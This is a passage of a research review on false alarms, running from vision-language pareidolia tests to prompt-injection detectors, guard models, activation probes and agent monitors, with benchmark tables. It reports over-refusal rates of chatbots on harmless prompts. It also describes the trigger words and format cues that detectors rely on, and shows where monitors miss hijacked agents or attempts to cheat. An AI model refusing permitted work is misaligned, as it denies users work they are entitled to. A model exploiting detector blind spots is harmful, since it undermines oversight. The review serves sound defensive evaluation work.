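The detector and the other models had different tasks. RetinaFace reports a face only if its score passes a threshold. The other models had to choose one of five categories. The instructions described four of these as kinds of face ("a human face", "an animal face" and so on), and the fifth, "other", meant none of the above. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL chose "other" for fewer than a fifth of the crops, while SmolVLM chose it for nearly nine in ten.

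A high rate of "human" answers does not show that a model responded to the face. To find out, Chen and colleagues made three controls for each of 400 photographs. One was a crop of the background from elsewhere in the same photograph. Another was the face-like region cut into an 8-by-8 grid of tiles and shuffled, which keeps the colours and textures but destroys the arrangement. The last was a blank patch in the region's average colour. The table gives the percentage of each that the models labelled human, along with their results on photographs of real people:

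| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | Blank patch | Real face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| CLIP, smaller | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 | 70.6 |
| CLIP, larger | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | not tested |
| ViT | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | not tested |

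Chen and colleagues define selectivity as the rate of "human" answers for the illusory faces minus the rate for a control. With the shuffled images as the control, LLaVA-1.5's selectivity is 34 percentage points and Qwen2-VL's is −8. The two models' results in the first column are almost identical, but only LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the arrangement of the face. Its mistakes resemble human pareidolia, in that something in the image does look like a face. SmolVLM was also selective, and it recognised nearly all the real faces while rejecting nearly all the illusory ones, so a forced choice need not cause overcalling.

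The controls also avoid a weakness in the labels, because nobody could reasonably read a plain beige square as a human face. A face in a tree stump, by contrast, could be seen as human or animal, and the labels record essentially one person's opinion, so some of the "human" answers may be reasonable.

Qwen2-VL labelled every blank patch as human. When the researchers asked it to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person in all 20, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same label and much the same description when they sent the question with no image. Its answer on a blank patch was therefore a default that came from the question and the model's training, not from anything in the patch.

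CLIP's errors had a different source. The model always returns the category whose text matches the image best, so it labels an image human even when "a human face" is a poor match, as long as the other four texts match slightly worse. Both versions labelled shuffled images human far more often than intact ones. If "human" counts as a yes, with real faces as the targets and shuffled objects as the noise, the smaller version's d′ is about −0.5, which is worse than guessing.

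Shuffling may also have increased false "human" labels by producing images unlike ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues tested whether the edges of the tiles were responsible, but both versions still labeled blurred images without any edges "human" about 84% of the time. However, drawing grid lines over the intact faces raised the smaller version's rate from 19% to 72%. The face-like arrangement was still there, so the odd texture was enough to cause that increase.

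### Changing the question

Chen and colleagues also kept the images the same and reworded the categories. When they gave only the five names, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11% of the illusory faces human. The share rose to 59% when they described the categories as kinds of face, and to 96% when they added that the crop might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. Qwen2-VL's share rose from 9% to 51% to 81%, and SmolVLM's rose only from 4% to 6%.

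The two increases in LLaVA-1.5's "human" answers were of different kinds. Describing the categories as kinds of face raised these answers for illusory faces but lowered them for blank patches, from 12% to none. A lower threshold for answering "human" would have raised both, so the descriptions must have changed what the model was responding to. With the widest wording, the model did seem to use a lower threshold, because it labelled nearly everything human, including every blank patch. A broader definition of "human" could justify more such answers for face-like objects, but hardly for blank patches.

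For CLIP, the description of "other" made a large difference. "None of the above" gives an image nothing to match, and the smaller version chose it for only 0.5% of shuffled images. "Not a face" worked no better on blank patches, 86% of which the model labelled human. Chen and colleagues also tried giving each category four texts, with "other" described in concrete terms such as "a random object without any face". The model then put 62% of the shuffled images and 98% of the blank patches in "other". The texts for the other categories changed too, so the new description of "other" may not explain all of the improvement. Even with these texts, the larger CLIP labelled 58% of one kind of scrambled image human.

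An earlier experiment found that a misleading word can have a similar effect. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini pictures that resemble famous optical illusions but contain no trick, such as two lines that look different in length because they are. The models mistook most of these for illusions, and all or nearly all of them when Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion". People also report more faces when experimenters tell them to expect more. Ullman's test covered only ten illusions, however, and the models are now old.

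### Larger models and missing images

Qwen2-VL has only about two billion parameters, but larger models also describe things that are not there. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked repeatedly to diagnose medical images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than a normal result or no diagnosis. A model's default answer can therefore lean towards the alarming category.

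The way these models are trained probably explains the problem. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that training examples normally pair each question with the right image. A model can therefore ignore the image with little penalty when the question makes the answer predictable, and it is never penalised for inventing an answer when the image is missing. They tested this explanation by adding blank and mismatched images to the training, with a refusal as the correct answer. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of such cases in which the model invented an answer fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mistakes involved mismatched images of the same general kind as the right one, such as the wrong chest X-ray.

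The type of question also matters in these tests. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked four models questions about several views of a scene but withheld the images. Three of the models never refused to answer. The fourth, Gemma 4, refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial layout but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count objects. It may have refused so few counting questions because a request to count chairs, for example, presupposes that there are chairs.

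Vision models may report things that usually appear in a kind of image even when they are missing from the one shown. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited 118 photographs to remove an expected part, such as an aeroplane's engines, and asked ten models whether the part was visible. The models found at least 93% of the parts in the original photographs. In the edited ones, they reported the missing part between 25% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 56% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this error, it mostly called the part visible but hard to see.

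Guo and colleagues found that object detectors made a different mistake on the same images. One detector, OWLv2, showed the usual trade-off between hits and false alarms. At its default threshold, it rarely reported parts that were missing, but it also overlooked some that were present. When the researchers lowered the threshold to find more of the real parts, it began to confuse similar things, such as two different holes in a drinking fountain.

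### What carries over to text

Some of these results depend on how a model chooses its answer, so they apply to text as much as to images. Any classifier that must pick the best match from a list will assign an unfamiliar input to one of the listed categories, and if the harmless category is vague, the input may well be assigned to a harmful one. A language model is in the same position as CLIP when it must classify a request by type of harm and its only harmless option is "none of the above".

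A harm classifier with one score and a threshold is closer to RetinaFace, which missed unfamiliar faces far more often than it detected faces that were not there. The vision experiments do not establish whether narrow training makes such a classifier raise false alarms. Its score usually reflects whether an input is more like the harmful or the harmless training examples, so an input that resembles neither could fall on either side of the threshold.

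The reasoning behind the controls also applies to text. A monitor that flags 50% of some class of documents might be responding to their content, their format or its own instructions, and the flag rate alone doesn't show which. Testers can separate these causes by running the monitor on matched inputs with the content removed. If the monitor is a language model with a written definition of harm, it is also worth testing whether rewording the definition changes the flag rate. The size of the effect in vision models will not carry over to text monitors, since it differed greatly even between LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM.

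The peak at middling complexity applies to text classifiers only by analogy. A dangerous request doesn't have a few parts in fixed positions, as a face does, and a text classifier may not penalise irrelevant material the way the model penalises stray parts. If it simply responds to alarming terms wherever they occur, false alarms should keep rising, rather than peak, as documents get longer and more technical.

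The effect of animal faces is a more promising analogy. It suggests that a classifier trained to block all biology as a precaution might also flag subjects that nobody labelled as harmful, such as chemistry. Developers could test this by training two otherwise identical classifiers, one on weapons requests alone and one on weapons requests plus ordinary biology, and comparing their false alarm rates on chemistry questions.

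## Why harm classifiers score unfamiliar harmless text as harmful

In the running example, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 9.2% if unfamiliar harmless inputs score one standard deviation higher on average than familiar ones. If their scores are also 1.5 times as spread out, the threshold of 2.33 is only (2.33 − 1)/1.5 = 0.89 of their own standard deviations above their mean, and 18.8% of them score above it.

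| Harmless inputs | Mean | Standard deviation | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| More spread out | 0 | 1.5 | 6.0% |
| Higher | 1 | 1 | 9.2% |
| Higher and more spread out | 1 | 1.5 | 18.8% |
| Lower and more spread out | −1 | 1.5 | 1.3% |

A wider spread of scores alone multiplies false alarms by six, because the threshold lies in the tail of the distribution. In the last row, unfamiliar inputs score lower than familiar ones on average but still cause slightly more false alarms. Four features of classifiers and their training data can raise or spread out the scores of harmless text, and each can also make a classifier miss harmful text.

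### No label for the unfamiliar

Many classifiers compare a text with a fixed list of labels and turn the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(label k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score for label k, and the sum covers all the labels. The probabilities always add up to 1, even if the text fits none of the labels. Suppose a classifier has two labels, "ordinary request" and "encoded attack" (an attack disguised in a code such as Base64), and a user pastes in a knitting pattern full of abbreviations. The pattern fits both labels badly, with a raw score of −6 for "ordinary request" and −4 for "encoded attack". Softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, so "encoded attack" gets a probability of 88%, just as it would if the scores were 4 and 6.

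An uncertain classifier can still give harmless text a high harm score if most of its categories are harmful. For example, a classifier with four harmful categories and one harmless one might give each a probability of 20% when nothing in the text favors one over another. A system that adds up the harmful categories would then put the chance of harm at 80%.

A classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has the same limitation. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard called LLaDA-Guard that estimates how well each label explains the text:

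score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A very strange text could be extremely improbable under both labels and still get a high score. Lek and colleagues also train the model to give the training texts a high probability under their correct label, because training only on the difference between the two probabilities would allow both to be low. The final decision still uses only the difference.

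Vision models forced to choose a label classified shuffled images as human. Most harm classifiers have a harmless label, but they don't always assign it to harmless text. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists mistakes by a guard model that sorts text into categories. In one, it flagged a harmless prompt about asking someone on a date as sexual content.

The lack of a "none of these" option also causes classifiers to miss harmful text when the harmless label covers a broader range of text than the harmful one. If developers train a classifier on a huge variety of "safe" text but only a few narrow topics of "unsafe" text, unfamiliar inputs, including new kinds of attack, will tend to fit "safe" better.

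### Scores that grow with distance

A classifier can also extend a trend beyond the data that supported it. Suppose it estimates the log-odds of harm as −4 + 0.5n, where n is the number of technical terms in the text, and no training example had more than ten. At n = 10, the estimated probability of harm is 73%. For a harmless manual with 40 technical terms, the log-odds are 16, so the estimated probability is nearly 100%. If the slope were negative, the classifier would assign a near-zero probability of harm to the manual, but also to weapon instructions with as many technical terms.

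Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common kind of neural network can become almost certain of a label when the input is far from its training data. A ReLU network replaces negative values with zero between its layers, so its raw scores are linear functions of the input within each region of the input space. If you multiply an input x by a growing factor α, it eventually stays within one region, where the raw score for label k is αv_k·x + a_k. As α grows further, the label with the largest v_k·x outscores the others by an increasing margin, and its probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction x, under a mild condition on the network.

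The theorem does not specify which label the classifier will choose, so it gives no reason to expect "harmful" more often than "harmless". It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas pixels have a maximum brightness and text classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length. Hein and colleagues still found high confidence in some tests on real images and bounded noise. A network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 95% on similar photographs, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on noise. One trained on handwritten digits was only 46% confident on noise.

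Later work has made unlimited growth look less likely in modern classifiers. Most text classifiers use layer normalisation, or a close variant, which rescales the activations within a layer to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such step bounds the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. In their small experiments, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off. However, scores can level off above the threshold and still cause false alarms.

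*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that many networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Across eight datasets, one of them text, outputs tended to move towards the answer a network would give if it had to ignore the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each label in its training data. The paper traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activations, so the network's constant terms determined the output. It also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

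If a harm classifier drifts in this way, its default score will be roughly the proportion of harmful examples in its training data, and false alarms depend on whether that score exceeds the threshold. Prompt injection is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions, often hidden in a document or web page. The proportion of attacks in the training data varies a lot between injection detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used data with 53% attacks, while *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) used data with about 20%. At a threshold of 0.5, if the detectors drifted completely to the average, those in *PIDS-Bench* would flag all unfamiliar text and the one in *InjecGuard* would flag none of it.

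In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim gave one of their detectors 1,472 harmless texts on subjects such as computer security and prompt design. It scored 63% of them at 0.1 or below and 32% at 0.9 or above, with few in between. This split does not look like drift, however. The texts were new to the detector but had much in common with the attacks it was trained on.

### Words that stood in for harm

Classifiers learn whatever features separate harmful from harmless text in training, including words that merely tend to accompany harm. Suppose "ignore" appears in 30% of the attacks in the training data and 0.3% of the harmless texts. A classifier could reasonably learn to multiply the odds of an attack by 100 whenever the word appears, so odds of 1 to 50 would become 2 to 1. Suppose a programmer then asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. Among programmers' questions, "ignore" may be as common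 in harmless text as in attacks. In that case the word should not change the odds, but the classifier still multiplies them by 100.

Keyword filters show how little such words can mean in a new setting. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of discussions on the software site GitHub for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. Automatic filtering left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Of the false alarms, 53 were ordinary English such as "new instructions", and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks. People who discuss attacks may use these phrases more than attackers do. In Shire and Kim's tests, a simple keyword detector flagged 23% of the harmless texts about security and related subjects, but only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test set.

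Adding more cues can also increase false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an injection filter that gained a new detector, which treats words such as "show" and "reveal" as synonyms. False alarms on one set of 339 harmless sentences then rose from three to thirteen.

That set is NotInject, which Li and Liu built to measure this problem. They ranked words by how often they appeared in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless requests, then calculated the difference:

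Δr(w) = rank among harmless requests − rank among attacks

A word that is 20th among attacks and 900th among harmless requests has a difference of 880, which makes it a candidate. A language model and three human raters removed candidates with no particular connection to attacks, which left 113 trigger words. The language model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three trigger words, with 113 sentences for each number, and people checked the results. Li and Liu compared the detectors of 2024 on these sentences, on ordinary harmless text and on real attacks:

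| Detector | NotInject flagged | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| Deepset | 95% | 66% | 92% |
| Fmops | 94% | 65% | 94% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43% | 14% | 49% |
| LakeraGuard | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |

The first three detectors flagged most harmless text whether or not it contained trigger words, so their NotInject results reflect a general tendency to flag text more than a reaction to particular words. ProtectAIv2 is a clearer example of a detector that learned to treat trigger words as a sign of an attack. Its false alarm rate was three times as high on NotInject as on ordinary text, and almost as high as its detection rate on attacks. Llama Guard 3 had hardly any false alarms, but it missed 72% of the attacks.

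NotInject sentences may differ from ordinary text in style as well as vocabulary. Li and Liu therefore checked their own detector more directly by feeding it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A lone word like "ignore" cannot be an attack, so any entry the detector flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks.

### More trigger words, more false alarms

Lek and colleagues ran newer guards on NotInject and broke down the false alarm rates by the number of trigger words:

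| Guard | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each trigger word had an independent 1.77% chance of making Granite raise a false alarm, three words would do so about 5.2% of the time. The actual rate was twice that, which fits with each word raising the score a little. If the scores follow a normal curve, each extra word raised them by about 0.4 standard deviations. But there were only two, six and twelve false alarms, so the pattern is more reliable than the size of the effect.

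These results are much better than those of 2024, but the comparison exaggerates the progress. The newer guards detect harmful content in general, so "ignore" was less likely to become a cue for them than for a detector trained on injections. A guard can also score zero because it rarely flags anything. ShieldGemma's largest version missed so much harm in other tests that its average F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, was 36 out of 100. LLaDA-Guard's zero is more impressive because its average F1 was 85, the highest of the group.

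Trigger words still cause false alarms in defences against injection. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested StruQ, a defence that trains the language model itself to resist injected instructions, on harmless text containing trigger words such as "ignore" and "override". StruQ refused 70–71% of this text, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. SecAlign, another such defence, refused at most 7% of ordinary sentences with trigger words but 45–65% of those that also concerned security. It seems to have learned to respond to trigger words combined with a security topic, rather than to trigger words alone.

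Cues can also come from outside the text a guard is supposed to judge. Lek and colleagues attached the same 250 safe replies to safe requests and then to unsafe ones, and asked guards to judge only the reply. With the unsafe requests, Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts was 42 percentage points higher and WildGuard's was 31 points higher. The rate changed by less than one point for NemoGuard, which has separate instructions for judging requests and replies.

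When the cue is missing, the same habit produces misses. GLiGuard, for example, missed harmful requests that used indirect phrasing and no explicit keywords.

### From identity terms to XSTest and OR-Bench

Researchers saw this problem in toxic-comment classifiers well before chatbots needed guards. If many of the training comments that mention gay people are insults, the word "gay" itself raises the toxicity score, and the classifier may flag a gay person's description of their own life. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, by Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), is an early reference on the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) cites it in an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs.

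Commercial systems still had the problem years later. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five moderation services and found that they relied heavily on group names. The services tended to flag counter-speech and neutral descriptions that mentioned Jews, Muslims, Black people or gay people, and they missed hate speech that used coded language.

XSTest, published by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues in 2024, applied the idea to chatbots with 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, is much larger and includes a hard subset of 1,319 prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on both. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but still refused between 6.2% (Claude Opus 5) and 32.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

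Those figures cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves. A separate classifier blocked a further 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts before Claude Opus 5 could answer, so it caused nearly three quarters of that model's apparent refusals. Retraining the model to refuse less would not prevent most of them.

Separate guards vary even more. Lek and colleagues tested them on PHTest, a similar collection of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". ShieldGemma's largest version flagged 2% of the prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5%, LLaDA-Guard 12%, WildGuard 23% and the smaller version of Granite 72%. LLaDA-Guard had no false alarms on NotInject, so a guard that handles one set of alarming words correctly can still raise false alarms on another.

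A good result on XSTest is also weak evidence of good performance on specialist subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the time on twelve biology prompts that the benchmark classes as benign, although some of these refusals may reflect a deliberately broad policy. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which asks models to simulate computer environments in text, four Claude models refused 41–80% of the items, and nearly all of these refusals came under restrictions on cyberattacks. The GlobeBench figures are shares of all items, so they are false alarm rates only if every item was harmless.

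### Harmless examples that leave the boundary open

A classifier keeps relying on a misleading cue after training when the data contains too few harmless examples with that cue. Suppose every harmful text in the training data has both technical vocabulary and harmful intent, and every harmless text has neither. A classifier could then label every training example correctly by looking only at vocabulary or only at intent. Training on this data doesn't favor intent, and vocabulary is usually easier to detect.

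A classifier that treats technical vocabulary as a sign of harm will flag a chemistry student's harmless question and miss a plainly worded request for help with a poisoning. Adding harmless technical questions to the training data would keep the classifier from learning this rule, because the rule would misclassify those examples.

*AgentRedBench* (2026) reports a real case of this gap in a guard trained to spot injected instructions in the data that software tools return to an AI agent. Its developers generated harmless data in the same formats as the attacks so that the guard could not use format as a cue. They then tried showing the guard the user's request as well, but they paired all the harmless data with requests from one set and all the attacks with requests from another, so the guard learned to recognise the set. It flagged 80% of harmless data paired with requests from the attack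 set, but only 60% of attacks paired with requests from the harmless set. Adding the missing combinations removed the false cue, but the guard then ignored the request altogether.

A training set can contain many harmless examples and still lack the kinds needed to prevent false alarms. Li and Liu had about 61,000 harmless examples, four times as many as attacks, yet the first version of their detector flagged 25% of NotInject. They then added 435 examples, mostly generated attacks, in formats that were rare in the data, such as emails and spreadsheets. The detector caught more attacks, but its false alarm rate on NotInject rose to 36%. Adding attacks without matching harmless examples seems to have shifted the decision boundary so that more harmless text was classified as an attack.

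*PIDS-Bench* had many harmless examples, but they were rather uniform. A language model had paraphrased all of them, mostly from two collections of general instructions. The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, falsely flagged 1.2% of similar harmless text but 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security and related subjects from public collections. A much simpler detector that only counts words and word pairs flagged 46% of the same prompts, so the problem is not specific to neural networks.

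Shire and Kim also tried every threshold and found none that kept a detector's F1 score on the main test at 0.95 or higher while bringing its false alarm rate on those 872 prompts below 10%. The lowest average for any design was 23%. This is consistent with the scores falling into two clusters. In the run they examined, only 5% of the harmless security texts scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so moving the threshold within that range could change few decisions.

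Unfamiliar formats caused even more false alarms. Shire and Kim took harmless texts of the same kind and wrapped them in a data format, buried them in other text or put an official-sounding instruction in front of them. The DeBERTa detector falsely flagged 38% of the full set of unaltered texts and 81% of the altered ones.

### When to expect false alarms and when to expect silence

Unfamiliarity alone does not predict false alarms. Shire and Kim tested another detector, based on the smaller model DistilBERT, on four specialist subjects that its training had not covered. It flagged 25% of harmless legal texts, though this varied widely between training runs, and caught 99% of attacks in legal language. With computer code, it flagged 3% of harmless texts and caught 44% of attacks. On medical texts, it made almost no mistakes of either kind. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes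 a classifier that flagged no coding or mathematics problems but flagged 3–6% of a collection of everyday instructions.

One detector can also score a text as harmful when another scores it as harmless. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, wrote harmless questions for six kinds of assistant, using trigger words from NotInject. PromptGuard flagged every question for a travel assistant and 24% of those for a Python programming assistant, whereas Deepset flagged 17% of the travel questions and 100% of the Python ones. Fmops flagged nothing in this test, harmful or harmless, although it had flagged 94% of NotInject in Li and Liu's test. The reversal is so complete that one of the two tests may have swapped the detector's labels.

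A classifier is most likely to wrongly flag harmless text that shares vocabulary, format or subject with the harmful training examples but not with the harmless ones. Examples are security documentation given to an injection detector, and ordinary biology text given to a bioweapons classifier trained on few harmless biology questions. Text that resembles neither group causes false alarms mainly when the classifier's default score is above the threshold, for instance because most of the training examples or most of the possible labels are harmful.

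A classifier is more likely to leave unfamiliar text unflagged when its harmless training examples are broad and varied, its harmful ones are narrow, and the new text lacks the cues that marked harm in training. A low false alarm rate under these conditions is poor evidence that the classifier can tell harmful from harmless text on the new subject, because harmful requests on that subject may lack those cues too. The DistilBERT detector, for example, raised few false alarms on harmless code but missed more than half of the attacks.

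## Measuring false alarms on new domains, tools and tasks

A detector's false alarm rate can differ greatly from one kind of harmless input to another. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a second batch of harmful requests. The probes flagged between 0% and 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Schwarz also had language models write 70 pairs of requests, and checked them by hand. Each pair has one request for harmful help and one for legitimate work on the same topic. At the same thresholds, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

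The probes seem to have learned to recognise dangerous topics more than dangerous requests. The thresholds also contributed, because Schwarz set them using only harmful requests and so put no limit on false alarms. But with new thresholds chosen on matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. Probes trained on matched pairs did much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in the three models Schwarz tried, so the activations did contain the distinction between dangerous topics and dangerous requests. A developer who had only the XSTest result would have expected hardly any false alarms.

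### Frozen thresholds and held-out sources

Developers have to set a threshold before new kinds of input arrive, so testers should also set it in advance. Choosing a new threshold for each test set instead measures how well the detector would work after someone had collected data from the new source. *Latent Undertow* (2026) gives a similar reason for keeping its threshold at 0.5 throughout.

The training data should also exclude everything from the same source as the test data. In ordinary cross-validation, developers shuffle all their data together and test on one random part after another, so the training data contains texts very similar to every test text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead trains a classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors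 of Hijacked LLM Agents*, report that cross-validation overstated the AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points compared with this method.

*Latent Undertow* used Fomin's method to test probes on 29 datasets. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points across held-out datasets, compared with about one point in cross-validation. Only seven of the datasets contain both harmful and harmless prompts. On an entirely harmless dataset, accuracy is 100% minus the false alarm rate, so varying false alarm rates probably account for part of the variation in accuracy.

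High scores on familiar data are also easy to get. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Testers also have to decide how finely to divide the harmless inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses separate false alarm rates for harmless prompts that tend to set off a probe and for hard negatives. Ordinary inputs also need their own rate. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes at their default threshold flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but about a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports high false alarm rates even on mundane inputs when they are very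 short and lack context, such as a question about a schedule.

General tests may also leave out specialist uses. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026), the guard model Granite Guardian 3 flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands to industrial machinery. Llama Guard 3 flagged only two, but it also let through 59 of 63 commands in two hazardous groups. Some of these commands are dangerous only when the machine is in a certain state, and neither guard had information about that state.

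### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a detector's true false alarm rate is p, and a tester tries it on n independent harmless inputs. The probability of no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on the 339 NotInject sentences, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.9%. At that rate, a service that received a million such sentences a day would block about 9,000.

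The same formula gives the size of test a developer needs. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5% takes 59 inputs without a single false alarm. A limit of 1% takes 299 inputs, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. (Schwarz gives an upper limit of 1.5% for a clean result on 250 prompts, rather than 1.2%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.)

A small test with a few false alarms is just as uncertain. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that a detector flagged five of 76 harmless conversations that resembled scams, such as genuine fraud alerts from a bank. Its false alarm rate was 6.6%, with a 95% interval from 2.8% to 14.5%. Llama Guard 3 flagged two of 49 industrial commands, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

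These bounds hold only for inputs of the kind tested and if the inputs are independent. If NotInject sentences with the same trigger word tended to pass or fail together, the effective sample size might be closer to 113, the number of trigger words, which would put the upper bound at 2.6%.

Agent monitors may check the same session many times, and Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that one false alarm at any step is enough to send a harmless session to a reviewer. If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate at each step and the steps are independent, it will flag 40% of harmless ten-step sessions and 64% of twenty-step ones. If errors at different steps tend to occur together, the rate per session will be lower, but never below 5%.

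### Flags that need no evidence

Content-free inputs are the text equivalent of the blank patches shown to vision models. *RBCorr* (2026) describes three: "N/A", an empty string and a mask symbol. If a monitor with its usual instructions reports misbehaviour in one of these, the input's content cannot have caused the report.

The result can also help correct the monitor's other answers. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) divides the probability of each answer by its probability on the content-free input, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a monitor gives "misbehaviour" a probability of 60% for "N/A" and 70% for a real transcript. The corrected odds are (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.6/0.4) = 1.56, or a probability of 61%, so the transcript itself supplied only weak evidence of misbehaviour.

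"N/A" is itself an unusual input, so a more realistic control is worth running too. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) examined whether monitors mistake an AI agent's honest failures for attempts to cheat. One monitor, a model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 77 of 162 honest failures (48%), but it also flagged 39 of 113 honest successes (35%). Most of its false alarms therefore had little to do with failure, which the researchers could not have known without the successes as a control.

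### Rare attacks, unseen tools and a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that read a record of the tools an agent used, such as email or payment services, and judge whether an attacker has hijacked it. They first looked at eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied this share. Six of the evaluations did not include a test on data from a second source.

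Abbasi and colleagues' main dataset, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic sessions from five domains, each with its own tools. Of these sessions, 5,536 are hijacked, 4,000 are ordinary, 1,500 are hard negatives and 1,500 are failed attacks. They trained a range of detectors on the dataset and set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt used to have a language model judge whether each action serves a goal the user did not set. This method needs no training, and the model makes the yes-or-no decision itself.

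| Detector | AUROC | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Behaviour and tool sequence | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5% |

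About half of the sessions in this test were hijacked. In such a balanced set, about 80% of the flags from the detector in the second row are correct, which looks respectable. Now suppose that only 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked. The detector catches about 15 of them and flags 188 harmless sessions, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Its AUROC is 0.879 in both cases. (The full-text detector raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, but that still allows a rate of 0.4%, which is why its precision could be as low as 77%.)

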